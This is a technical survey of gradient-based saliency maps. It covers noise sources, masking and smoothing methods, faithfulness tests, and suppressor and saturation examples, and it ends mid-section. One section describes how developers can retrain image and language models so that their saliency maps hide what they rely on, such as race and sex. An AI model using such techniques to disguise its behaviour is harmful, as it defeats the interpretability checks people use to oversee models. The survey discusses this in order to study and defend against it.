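# Masking Noisy Gradients in Saliency Maps: Effects on Faithfulness and on the Suppression of Irrelevant Features

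## Saliency maps, gradient noise and faithfulness

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one prediction of a neural network. The result is a heatmap over the pixels for an image classifier, or a score for each word for a text classifier. Most saliency maps start from the *input gradient*, the derivative of the network's output score with respect to each input feature. On ordinary networks, these maps tend to look speckled, with bright dots on sky and wall as well as on the recognised animal. Many methods try to reduce this noise, some by editing the gradients of a trained network and others by training the network differently. Researchers disagree about whether a cleaner map also reflects the network's behaviour more accurately. Dots can disappear from a map even though the network still responds to those pixels.

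### From the gradient to a heatmap

The usual argument for reading gradients as importance goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at that image. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels at each pixel.

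For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ outputs 3 for the input (3, 1). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 1 here, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals 3, so the input gradient is (1, 3). Adding 0.01 to x₁ raises the output by 0.01, while adding 0.01 to x₂ raises it by 0.03. A heatmap would therefore colour x₂ three times as strongly. This correctly describes tiny changes around this input, but it explains the output of 3 poorly, because setting either input to zero makes the output zero.

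Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, answers the question about contributions. It picks a neutral baseline input such as a black image, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

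The scores then add up to the difference in output between input and baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the product model gives each input a score of 1.5. With a baseline of (3, 0), the scores are 0 and 3, because only x₂ changes along the way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same function to argue that neither answer is an error, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

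Sundararajan and colleagues also made a sharper criticism of the plain gradient, that it can be zero for an input that affects the output. An example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and raising it from 0 caused the entire increase in output. Integrated gradients gives x the full score of 1.

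Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. That layer holds coarse grids, each recording where the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get its weight, adds up the weighted grids and drops the negative values. For the classifier VGG, the resulting map is only 14 by 14 cells and is stretched to cover the picture, which is partly why it looks smooth.

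### What a noisy map looks like

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show the gradient map for a photograph of a gazelle. Light pixels are scattered across the frame and only roughly match the regions a person would pick out. They also gradually added random noise to an image, too little for a person to see, and measured the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image.

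"Gradient noise" thus covers both dots scattered across one map and values that change sharply between inputs that look identical. The term implies that the values are meaningless, but Smilkov and colleagues were careful not to assume this. The scattered pixels may be central to how the network decides, in which case cleaning the map destroys information. Cleaning removes error if the problem is instead that the slope at a single point is a bad measure of importance.

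A speckled saliency map is little help to a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan drove a diagnosis, or to an engineer looking for a bug. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, warn that noisy gradients can credit the wrong features, which matters most in fields such as medicine, finance and autonomous driving. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, still describe the maps of standard methods as often noisy and unstable. But some of the speckle may reflect what the network actually uses. According to Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, ReLU networks do sometimes rely on individual pixels, and methods such as Grad-CAM lose some faithfulness by producing smoother maps.

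### Two senses of "irrelevant"

Much of the literature describes noise as gradient on irrelevant features. "Irrelevant" can mean either that the network does not use a feature or that the feature carries no evidence about the label. These meanings differ because a network can use a feature that carries no such evidence or ignore one that does.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixel values. A network trained on these images kept about the same accuracy, and its saliency maps were non-zero on the patch. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful. This seems to me too quick a step for the word "untruthful" to bear:

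 the patch carries no evidence about the label, but a non-zero derivative means that changing those pixels does change the score, if only slightly. For a feature on which the network's output does not depend at all, the derivative is exactly zero, so a plain gradient map cannot light it up. What the experiment establishes is that the network never learned to ignore the patch. Whether the map overstated the patch's influence is a further question, and its answer depends on how much the output moves when somebody alters the patch.

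Decoy MNIST, a dataset from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), provides a stronger example of a network using a feature it should ignore. Each image shows a handwritten digit with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% on the test, compared with 96% on a test without decoys. It still relied heavily on the square at test time.

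A network can also ignore features that are informative about the label. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built images in which objects in the centre and objects at the edge both carried evidence about the label. Their network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so the central objects were irrelevant to its predictions.

Ismail and colleagues start from the premise that irrelevant features should have gradients near zero if gradient explanations are faithful. This is true of features the network doesn't use, since changing them doesn't change the output. But when a feature is irrelevant because it carries no evidence about the label, the premise also requires the network to have learned to ignore it. If the network still responds to the feature, a faithful map should show that.

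### Masking the gradient, masking the input, penalising the gradient

Masking the gradient means setting some gradient values to zero while computing the map. Rectified Gradient, proposed by Kim and colleagues, does this layer by layer from the output back to the pixels. At each unit, it multiplies the activation by the incoming gradient and passes the gradient on only if the product exceeds a threshold. This doesn't change the network's weights or predictions, so a network that responded to a random patch still does, even if the patch is now dark on the map.

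Masking an input means replacing some of its features with uninformative values so that the network cannot use them. Masking the input to a trained network changes the output for that input but not the weights, while masking during training also changes the weights. In Ismail and colleagues' saliency guided training, each training step replaces the features with the lowest gradients (in images, with random values from the feature's range) and adds a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the original and masked inputs. Training adjusts the weights to keep this penalty low.

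Penalising the gradient also changes the network, without removing anything from the input. Ross and colleagues have a person mark the inputs that should not matter, and add to the training cost

λ · Σ (A · ∂/∂x Σₖ log ŷₖ)²

where A is 1 at a marked input and 0 elsewhere, ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k, the outer sum runs over all inputs of all examples, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. Marking nothing switches the term off; marking everything pushes all gradients down. The penalty acts on slopes at the training examples, and the flat function above is a reminder that a small slope at one point does not rule out a large effect from a bigger change.

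In research on adversarial attacks, "gradient masking" has a different meaning, unrelated to cleaning saliency maps. Attackers often use a network's gradients to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network err. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies the term to a defence that leaves the attacker without useful gradients, which can make a network look more robust than it is. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the effect in networks trained on voting data, where near-total confidence in predictions and limited numerical precision produced gradients of zero.

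### Four properties of a map

Faithfulness is the degree to which a saliency map ranks features by their real influence on the network's output. Researchers test for it because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, how reasonable a map looks does not show whether it is faithful.

A removal test deletes features from an input, starting with those the map ranks most salient, and records how fast the model's output falls. Alternatively, it adds the features to a blank input in the same order and records how fast the output rises. A steep curve counts as evidence that the map is faithful, but Sundararajan and colleagues objected early on that the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data, and that the score could drop for that reason alone.

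A randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the saliency map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey call passing this test necessary but not sufficient.

Localisation measures how much a map overlaps with a region that a person marked as relevant. On one Decoy MNIST image, the network mistook a 7 for a 3 because of the grey square, and the input gradient showed the square's role. A map that highlighted only the square would faithfully show what caused the mistake but would score zero for overlap with the digit.

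Localisation can also improve without a matching gain in faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour classifier on MRI scans, with and without an extra objective that rewards consistent Grad-CAM maps. With the objective, the most salient pixel fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. The removal tests gave mixed results. The score for restoring pixels improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the score for deleting them worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the score for removing whole regions stayed at 0.57. This is a case study with one dataset and one random seed, but it is enough to show that better localisation does not guarantee a better score on every faithfulness test.

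A saliency map is stable if it changes little when the input or the network's output changes little, and sparse if a few features hold most of the total score. Bhusal and colleagues measured both properties under adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the gradient maps became sparser, with their Gini index rising from 0.54 to 0.74. They also became less stable relative to the network's output, with the instability measure rising from 11.03 to 13.12. In a different network that Bhusal and colleagues described, accuracy on unaltered pictures had dropped from 89.9% to 79.9%.

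A saliency map can be stable and sparse without depending on the network. A map that highlights the same small spot in the middle of every picture would be perfectly stable and very sparse, and the spot would often land on the object because photographers tend to centre their subjects, but the map would carry no information about the classifier. Likewise, zeroing the smallest values in a map makes it sparser however the network uses those pixels, so a masked map's sparsity is not evidence of faithfulness.

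## What theory says about noisy gradients and relevance

Zeroing the scattered values in a saliency map may remove error or destroy information, depending on where those values come from. Researchers have proposed at least six sources since 2017. Some proposals concern what the network computes and others concern how well a gradient measures importance, so several can be true of the same network.

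### Where the noise might come from

The simplest proposal is that the noise correctly shows which pixels affect the network's output. If the output depends on pixels all over the picture, an accurate map should have dots all over it. Mehrpanah and colleagues develop this idea furthest. They describe a network's output as a sum of waves, with slow waves for gradual changes and fast waves for abrupt ones. They prove, under idealised conditions, that a network with more fast waves in its output also has a more speckled input gradient. The result covers data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

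They tested this by changing how sharply the network's units switch on. The function

softplus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

is a ReLU with a rounded corner, and the corner gets sharper as β grows. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with different values of β on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet, with ten random seeds each. The average frequency in the gradient maps rose with β on every dataset. On Imagenette it was 0.390 with ReLU units and 0.202 with β at 0.9, on a scale where lower means smoother.

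Sharper networks have noisier gradients, but the noisy pixels may matter little to the prediction, because taking a derivative magnifies fast waves. In f(x) = sin(x) + 0.01·sin(1000x), for example, the fast wave adds or subtracts at most 0.01. In the derivative, cos(x) + 10·cos(1000x), the fast wave is ten times as large as the slow one. The gradient correctly describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what produced the output.

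Mehrpanah and colleagues also define a measure of unfaithfulness, the "explanation gap". Many methods that clean a map in effect explain a smoother version of the network, and the gap is the squared distance between that version's gradient and the original network's. The plain gradient therefore always has a gap of zero. The gap measures how far a cleaned map has moved from the plain gradient, but it can't establish whether the plain gradient ranked the features correctly.

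A different explanation is based on the ReLU function, which has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones. A network of ReLU units therefore divides the space of possible images into regions, and its gradient is constant inside each region but jumps at every border. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that much of the visible noise comes from such "essentially meaningless local variations". If so, the average gradient over a small neighbourhood is more informative than the gradient at one point. They also allowed that averaging might sharpen maps for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

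Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, measured how erratic such gradients can get. They built networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights, then computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the derivative at one input was almost no help in predicting the derivative at the next.

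According to their theorem, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is 1/2^L in a network with L layers. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every ReLU unit along it is active. Suppose each input activates half the units in a layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both inputs. Then half of the units that are active for one input are also active for the other. A path through L layers that contributes for one input therefore has a probability of (1/2)^L of contributing for the other, and this share of common paths determines the correlation. After ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001.

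Gradients shatter much less in residual networks, where shortcuts carry each layer's input around the layer. Balduzzi and colleagues predict that if these networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, the correlation between gradients will be about 0.1 after 100 layers. They predict 0.7 if the network also scales each layer's contribution down to a tenth.

This is only indirect evidence about speckle in real saliency maps. The analysis applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce shattering. The assumption about shared units suits two unrelated images better than two nearly identical ones. The theorem also compares gradients at different inputs, while speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels in a single map.

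Kim and colleagues, who proposed Rectified Gradient, trace the noise to irrelevant features that pass through ReLU units. A pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if at least one unit is active in every layer above it. They think trained networks pass background features about as readily as object features. To test this, they outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs and switched off activations at intermediate layers in random order, either on the object or on the background. Switching off the object's activations reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class more than switching off the background's did. Yet units seemed to activate about as often in both regions.

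They judged that last point by eye and left the counting to later work. The experiment also shows only that the background mattered less than the object, not that the network didn't use it. Their layer-by-layer view of a photograph of a lighter on a plain background is more persuasive. The gradient on the background was small in the upper layers and grew through repeated multiplication on the way down to the pixels. This suggests how a weak dependence could end up as a bright dot.

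Downsampling layers are another source of noise. Max-pooling, a common way to shrink the grids in a convolutional network, keeps only the largest value in each small block. If a block holds 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 1.0, the layer outputs 5.0. During backpropagation, it passes the whole gradient to that one position and nothing to the other three, which leaves a checkerboard pattern across the whole image. Average pooling would pass a quarter of the gradient to each position.

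In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues traced the gradient back through the image classifier ResNet50 and found that its high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the effect. They also filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient and used the filtered gradient to predict how small perturbations would change the output. The prediction error was close to that of the full gradient and well below that of a zero, shuffled or random gradient, which suggests that the high frequencies carried little information, at least for those perturbations. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) adopts this account and attributes the poor scores of gradient methods on convolutional networks to pooling.

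The jumps also appeared in an untrained ResNet50. Since an untrained network has learned nothing, this is evidence against reading every dot as something the network has learned to look for. Muzellec and colleagues call the speckle "artifacts", a term that needs some care because the gradient through a max-pooling layer is correct. Raising the 4.9 by 0.01 leaves the output unchanged, as the gradient indicates, but the gradient is misleading because raising the same value by 0.2 would change the output.

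The most recent proposal, *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026), argues that when several internal features hold the same information, the gradient spreads across all of them and the map blurs. It therefore trains networks to decorrelate their features. But redundancy spreads the map over more pixels only when the correlated features depend on different pixels, for instance when one responds to a bird's beak and the other to its wing. The network then uses both, so the wider map is accurate. If two features are instead exact copies of one quantity h, and the output is their sum, 2h, the gradient divides equally between the copies. By the chain rule, the gradient at the pixels is still 2∇h, the same as if one feature had carried the full weight.

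The remaining candidate explanation is saturation, where the score barely changes with small changes to the input. Kim and colleagues present it as a reason why important features receive low saliency. It can also give unimportant features high saliency, as a two-feature example will show.

### How far curvature limits the change in a map

If the trouble is that gradients change too quickly from one input to the next, it would help to know what controls the speed. Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound for the simplest possible case, a model with a single layer,

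f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩),

where ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the inputs and H is a smooth activation function. Write s for the weighted sum at x and s′ for the weighted sum at a nearby input x′. The derivation has four steps.

1. By the chain rule, the input gradient at x is H′(s)·w.
2. The gradients at the two inputs therefore differ by (H′(s′) − H′(s))·w, a vector of length |H′(s′) − H′(s)|·‖w‖.
3. By the mean value theorem, H′(s′) − H′(s) equals H″(ξ)·(s′ − s) for some ξ between s and s′, so its size is at most sup|H″|·|s′ − s|, where sup|H″| is the greatest curvature H has anywhere.
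4. Because s′ − s = ⟨w, x′ − x⟩, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size to ‖w‖·‖x′ − x‖.

Putting these together gives

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ sup|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

If a sigmoid is applied to a weighted sum of the inputs and the weight vector has length 10, the gradient can be up to 2.5 long. Between two inputs 0.1 apart, the gradient changes by at most 0.96, because the sigmoid's curvature never exceeds about 0.096. Halving the weights would cut the limit on this change to a quarter. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a reason to train networks to have low curvature instead of repairing their saliency maps afterwards.

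For integrated gradients with a baseline u, they obtain a similar limit:

(sup|H′| · ‖w‖ + ½ · sup|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − u‖) · ‖x′ − x‖.

The term ‖x − u‖ means that the guarantee weakens as the baseline moves further from the input.

The single-layer model's gradient is always a multiple of the same vector w, so only the overall brightness of the map can change from input to input, not its pattern. After the usual rescaling, every image gets the same plain-gradient heatmap. Speckle and instability in real maps consist of pixels changing relative to one another, which requires more than one layer, so the bound is at best an analogy for deep networks.

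It also requires H to be smooth, which ReLU is not. Two inputs on either side of ReLU's corner can be arbitrarily close together, yet the gradient jumps from zero to w between them. The softplus function has a maximum curvature of β/4, so the bound grows without limit as β rises and the function approaches ReLU.

The usual fix is to study a smoothed version of the network, whose output at each input is the average over small random perturbations of that input. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) extends its stability results to ReLU networks this way, although the constants in those results cannot be computed exactly for a deep network. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the smoothed network when it averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Sarpong and Commey describe the signed average as an exact gradient of the smoothed model. The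 stability guarantee therefore covers SmoothGrad's map but not the plain gradient of the original ReLU network.

Finally, the inequality limits how much the gradient changes with the input, but has no term for change in the output. That may be why it fits Bhusal and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made maps steadier under input noise, but not their finding that it made maps less steady relative to the network's output. Low curvature is also not a sign of faithfulness, because where a function is completely flat, its gradient is stable but can still misrepresent which features matter.

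### A large effect with no slope

The earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat in this way at x = 2, although its output of 1 there is entirely due to x. Sundararajan and colleagues formalized this objection as a requirement they call Sensitivity(a), which the plain gradient fails. If an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score.

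A second feature shows how saturation can produce what looks like noise. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.01·x₂

and take the input (2, 2), where the output is 1.02. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 0.02. The input gradient is (0, 0.01). Heatmaps usually rescale their values so that the largest one is brightest, and this heatmap would therefore show x₂ at full brightness and x₁ as black. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1 and 0.02, in line with the two effects.

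Any method that masks small gradients would discard x₁ here and keep x₂, producing a map that is as sparse as possible but ranks the two features in exactly the wrong order. A milder form of this error can occur whenever a classifier is very confident. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that the training loss and its gradient are both close to zero for highly confident predictions, so leftover noise from training can easily dominate the map. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this insensitivity leads gradients to focus on irrelevant features in practice, and they give a photograph of a fireboat as an example.

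### A useful feature with no evidence about the label

Saturation makes the gradient too small for a feature that matters. A suppressor variable has a large gradient even though it is unrelated to the label, and that gradient correctly reflects the network's sensitivity to the variable.

Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d is random noise, independent of the label, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2. A model sees two features,

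x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d,

and computes f = x₁ − x₂. The noise cancels, f equals y, and the sign of f gives the correct label every time. On its own x₂ is useless for predicting y. But if somebody fixes x₂ at 0, the model's output becomes y + d, which has the right sign only when the noise fails to outweigh the label. That happens with probability Φ(0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so accuracy falls from 100% to about 69%.

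The input gradient is (1, −1), so a heatmap of absolute values colours both features equally. If the second sensor records the noise at a tenth of its strength, so that x₂ = d/10, cancelling the noise requires f = x₁ − 10·x₂. The gradient for the feature unrelated to the label is then ten times as large in magnitude as the gradient for the informative one.

Integrated gradients has the same problem. In the original version, with y = 1 and d = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 4 and the suppressor, x₂, a score of −3. The scores add up to the output, as they should, but the suppressor's score is still large.

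Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described the problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings, where a sensor that picks up none of the signal of interest can get a large weight because it helps to cancel noise in the others. They proposed using the covariance between each feature and the model's output instead of the feature's weight. In the example, x₁ has a covariance of 1 with f and x₂ has a covariance of 0, so the suppressor is no longer marked as relevant. In 2017 Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues extended this reasoning to neural networks with a method called PatternNet. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what a range of popular methods do on a two-feature problem with correlated noise, and found that most give the suppressor a non-zero score.

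Whether that score is a mistake depends on what the reader wants from the map. A neuroscientist looking for the sensors that carry a signal wants (1, 0), and would pick the wrong sensor from a gradient map. An engineer who needs to know what happens if the second sensor breaks wants to see x₂, because the model loses almost a third of its accuracy without it. The covariance map marks x₂ as irrelevant. Under the definition of faithfulness as ranking features by their real influence on the output, this makes the covariance map unfaithful, however well it separates signal from noise.

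This matters for both ways of cleaning a map. Masking the gradient of x₂ makes the model look as if it uses only x₁, but a model that did so would be right 69% of the time. If an expert correctly marks x₂ as unrelated to the label, penalising its gradient during training pushes the model towards using only x₁, which would make it less accurate. Suppressing the response to an irrelevant feature is safe when the feature is a misleading shortcut, such as the grey square in Decoy MNIST, but when the feature is a suppressor, it removes something the model needs. An expert would mark both kinds of feature the same way.

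### The same predictions with different gradients

So far the gradient has at least belonged to the function that makes the prediction. In most classifiers even this needs checking. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, because each exponential gains a factor exp(g(x)) that cancels between the numerator and denominator. However, the gradient of each logit gains the term ∇g(x), and g can be anything.

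For example, suppose a two-class classifier has logits f₁ = 2x₁ and f₂ = 0. The gradient of the first logit is (2, 0). Adding 100·x₂ to both logits changes that gradient to (2, 100), so the map now shows x₂ as far more important than x₁. The map is accurate about the logit, but it doesn't explain the classification, because changing x₂ cannot alter either class probability.

One fix is to differentiate the log-probability. Its gradient is ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ, and ∇g cancels because the probabilities sum to 1. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the difference on the image classifier VGG19. After an alteration that did not change the probabilities, Grad-CAM maps of the logit kept highlighting the upper left corner of the image, while maps computed after the softmax stayed the same.

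Switching from logits to probabilities brings saturation back, because probabilities flatten out as they approach 1. There is also no agreed practice for which of the two to explain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods performed quite differently on logits and probabilities, and that logits gave better localisation. Choosing the output with the best localisation may therefore mean choosing logits, which the shift argument undermines.

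Srinivas and Fleuret show that the gradient of the loss is also vulnerable to tampering, though in a weaker sense, because the tampering slightly changes the function, while the logit shift does not. As in the earlier sine example, adding a small, rapid wave ε·sin(mx) to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as m·ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but the slope, and so the saliency map, can change by as much as 10.

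If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is surprising that those of ordinary networks look even roughly like the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a logit can also act as a model of what images of a class look like. Under this interpretation, exp(fᵢ(x)) is proportional to how probable image x is within class i, and the gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of that class, rather than what separates the class from others.

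They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using an ordinary network with 78.0% accuracy and three variants. The first variant was trained with an extra term, score matching, which improved this hidden model of images but lowered accuracy to 72.2%. The second had a term that made the hidden model worse, and the third penalised large gradients. To compare the maps, they replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks, and most with maps from the network whose hidden model had been made worse.

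In a follow-up test, Srinivas and Fleuret used the maps of all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. Surprisingly, maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks ranked the pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. One reading is that these gradients are poor guides to the network's behaviour. But the result also means that a map can do well on a removal test without containing any information about the network being tested, as long as networks trained on the same pictures rely on roughly the same parts of them. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that practitioners should avoid logit gradients for interpretation where they can.

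### Networks altered to mislead

A developer could exploit this freedom to hide what a model does. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a developer whose income classifier relies on race and sex, and who adjusts the model until its saliency map no longer shows those features. They did this on a standard income dataset with essentially no change in accuracy.

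For image classifiers, they trained existing networks further to keep classifying ImageNet photographs correctly while producing a map of the attacker's choosing. In one version, the map had to highlight the frame of the picture whatever was in it. For Grad-CAM on ResNet50, this succeeded by their criterion on 97.3% of 10,000 test images, and the network's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%. In another version, they trained the network on pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine to swap the maps for the two classes. This worked on about 95% of test images for VGG19 with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn. It almost never worked for a third network, DenseNet121.

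Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed how the network reaches its decisions, in which case the new map might be correct. They used a DenseNet121 trained to hide the pixels that Grad-CAM had originally ranked highest. Deleting pixels in the order of the original map hurt the original and altered networks almost equally, which suggests that both still relied on much the same parts of the picture. Deleting them in the order of the new map did less damage than deleting pixels at random, so the new map no longer reflected what the network relied on.

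SmoothGrad was harder to fool. Heo and colleagues could get a convincing false map from it on VGG19 only by giving up around 10% of the network's top-five accuracy. This fits the explanation based on sharp local slopes. An attacker can change the function's slope sharply at a point without changing its value much, but changing the average slope over a neighbourhood requires changing the values too. The result supports smoothing, but it concerns deliberate tampering, and an untampered network may have a different kind of noise.

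Language models have the same weakness. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a second model, a "facade", whose gradients were concentrated on chosen words such as "the" and "of", and merged its layers with those of the original model. The facade's gradients outweighed the original ones, while the predictions stayed the same. Saliency maps then marked unimportant words as highly important in text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The facade also distorted the results of two other gradient-based tools, one that strips an input down to its essential words and one that searches for small changes that would make the model err.

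*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) traces the problem to directions in which real data never vary. Photographs occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel grids. Suppose x₂ is 0 in every real input, and a model computes f = x₁ + c·x₂. Its gradient is (1, c), so someone can manipulate the saliency map by changing c without affecting the model's predictions on real inputs.

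*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* proposes projecting the map onto the directions in which real data vary, which here turns (1, c) into (1, 0) for any value of c. The projection hides the fact that the model would respond to x₂ if x₂ changed. That seems acceptable for explaining decisions about real inputs, and a lack of variation in real data is a more principled reason to discard part of a gradient than its messy appearance. The difficulty is knowing which directions to keep. Estimating them for large photographs like those in ImageNet takes a lot of computation and is hard to do well.

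## Methods that mask or smooth the gradients of a trained network

Most methods for cleaning a saliency map use simpler rules than projecting it onto the directions in which real data vary. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes methods that change how the gradient travels back through the network from methods that add random noise and average the results. Other methods filter the gradient or change the path that integrated gradients follows. None of these methods alters the network, so a cleaned map is an improvement only if it describes the network's behaviour better than the plain gradient does.

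### Blocking gradients at ReLU units

Backpropagation computes the input gradient layer by layer, starting at the output. Suppose a ReLU unit has activation a, and the gradient R arrives from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes R on if the unit is active (a > 0) and passes on zero if it isn't. Three methods use a different test:

- Deconvolution passes R on if R > 0, even if the unit is inactive.
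- Guided Backpropagation passes R on if both a > 0 and R > 0.
- Rectified Gradient passes R on if a·R > τ, where the threshold τ is a chosen percentile q of all the products a·R in that layer.

For four made-up units, the tests give these results:

| a | R | a·R | Ordinary gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation | Rectified Gradient, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
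| 2 | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the pixels, Rectified Gradient multiplies the remaining gradient by the pixel's value and sets negative results to zero.

Kim and colleagues prove that Rectified Gradient generalises Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, provided those methods also end with this multiplication and cut. Because ReLU activations are never negative, setting τ = 0 makes the product a·R positive exactly when a and R are both positive, which is the test in Guided Backpropagation. For Deconvolution, they replace a with a + ε for some small positive ε. Since a + ε is always positive, the product has the same sign as R. This changes the rule, so no choice of τ alone turns Rectified Gradient into Deconvolution.

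Kim and colleagues use a linear model, f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄, with activations (3, 2, 1, 0), to explain why they multiply each activation by its gradient. The four terms contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0. The largest activation is a₁, and the largest gradient belongs to a₄, which contributes nothing. The largest absolute product belongs to a₃ and the largest signed product to a₂. Kim and colleagues chose the signed product because they count a unit as important if it raises the class score, since a classifier picks the class with the highest score. They also tried absolute products in every layer below the last, but those maps often missed the object's distinctive features or highlighted the background.

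### Evidence that disappears

Choosing the signed product means leaving out evidence against the class. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

at the input (2, 1), where the output is 1. The input gradient is (1, −1). The two ReLU units have activations 2 and 1, so their products a·R are 2 and −1. Rectified Gradient with τ = 0 lets only the first gradient through, and multiplying by the input gives the scores (2, 0). But deleting x₂, by setting it to zero, doubles the output from 1 to 2. The plain gradient times the input would give (2, −1), which matches the effect of deleting each feature.

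A reader of the cleaned map can't distinguish x₂ from a feature that the network ignores. The map can also rank features in the wrong order. If the model has an extra term 0.01·ReLU(x₃), with x₃ = 1, the scores become (2, 0, 0.01). The map then ranks x₃ above x₂, although deleting x₂ changes the output a hundred times as much as deleting x₃ does.

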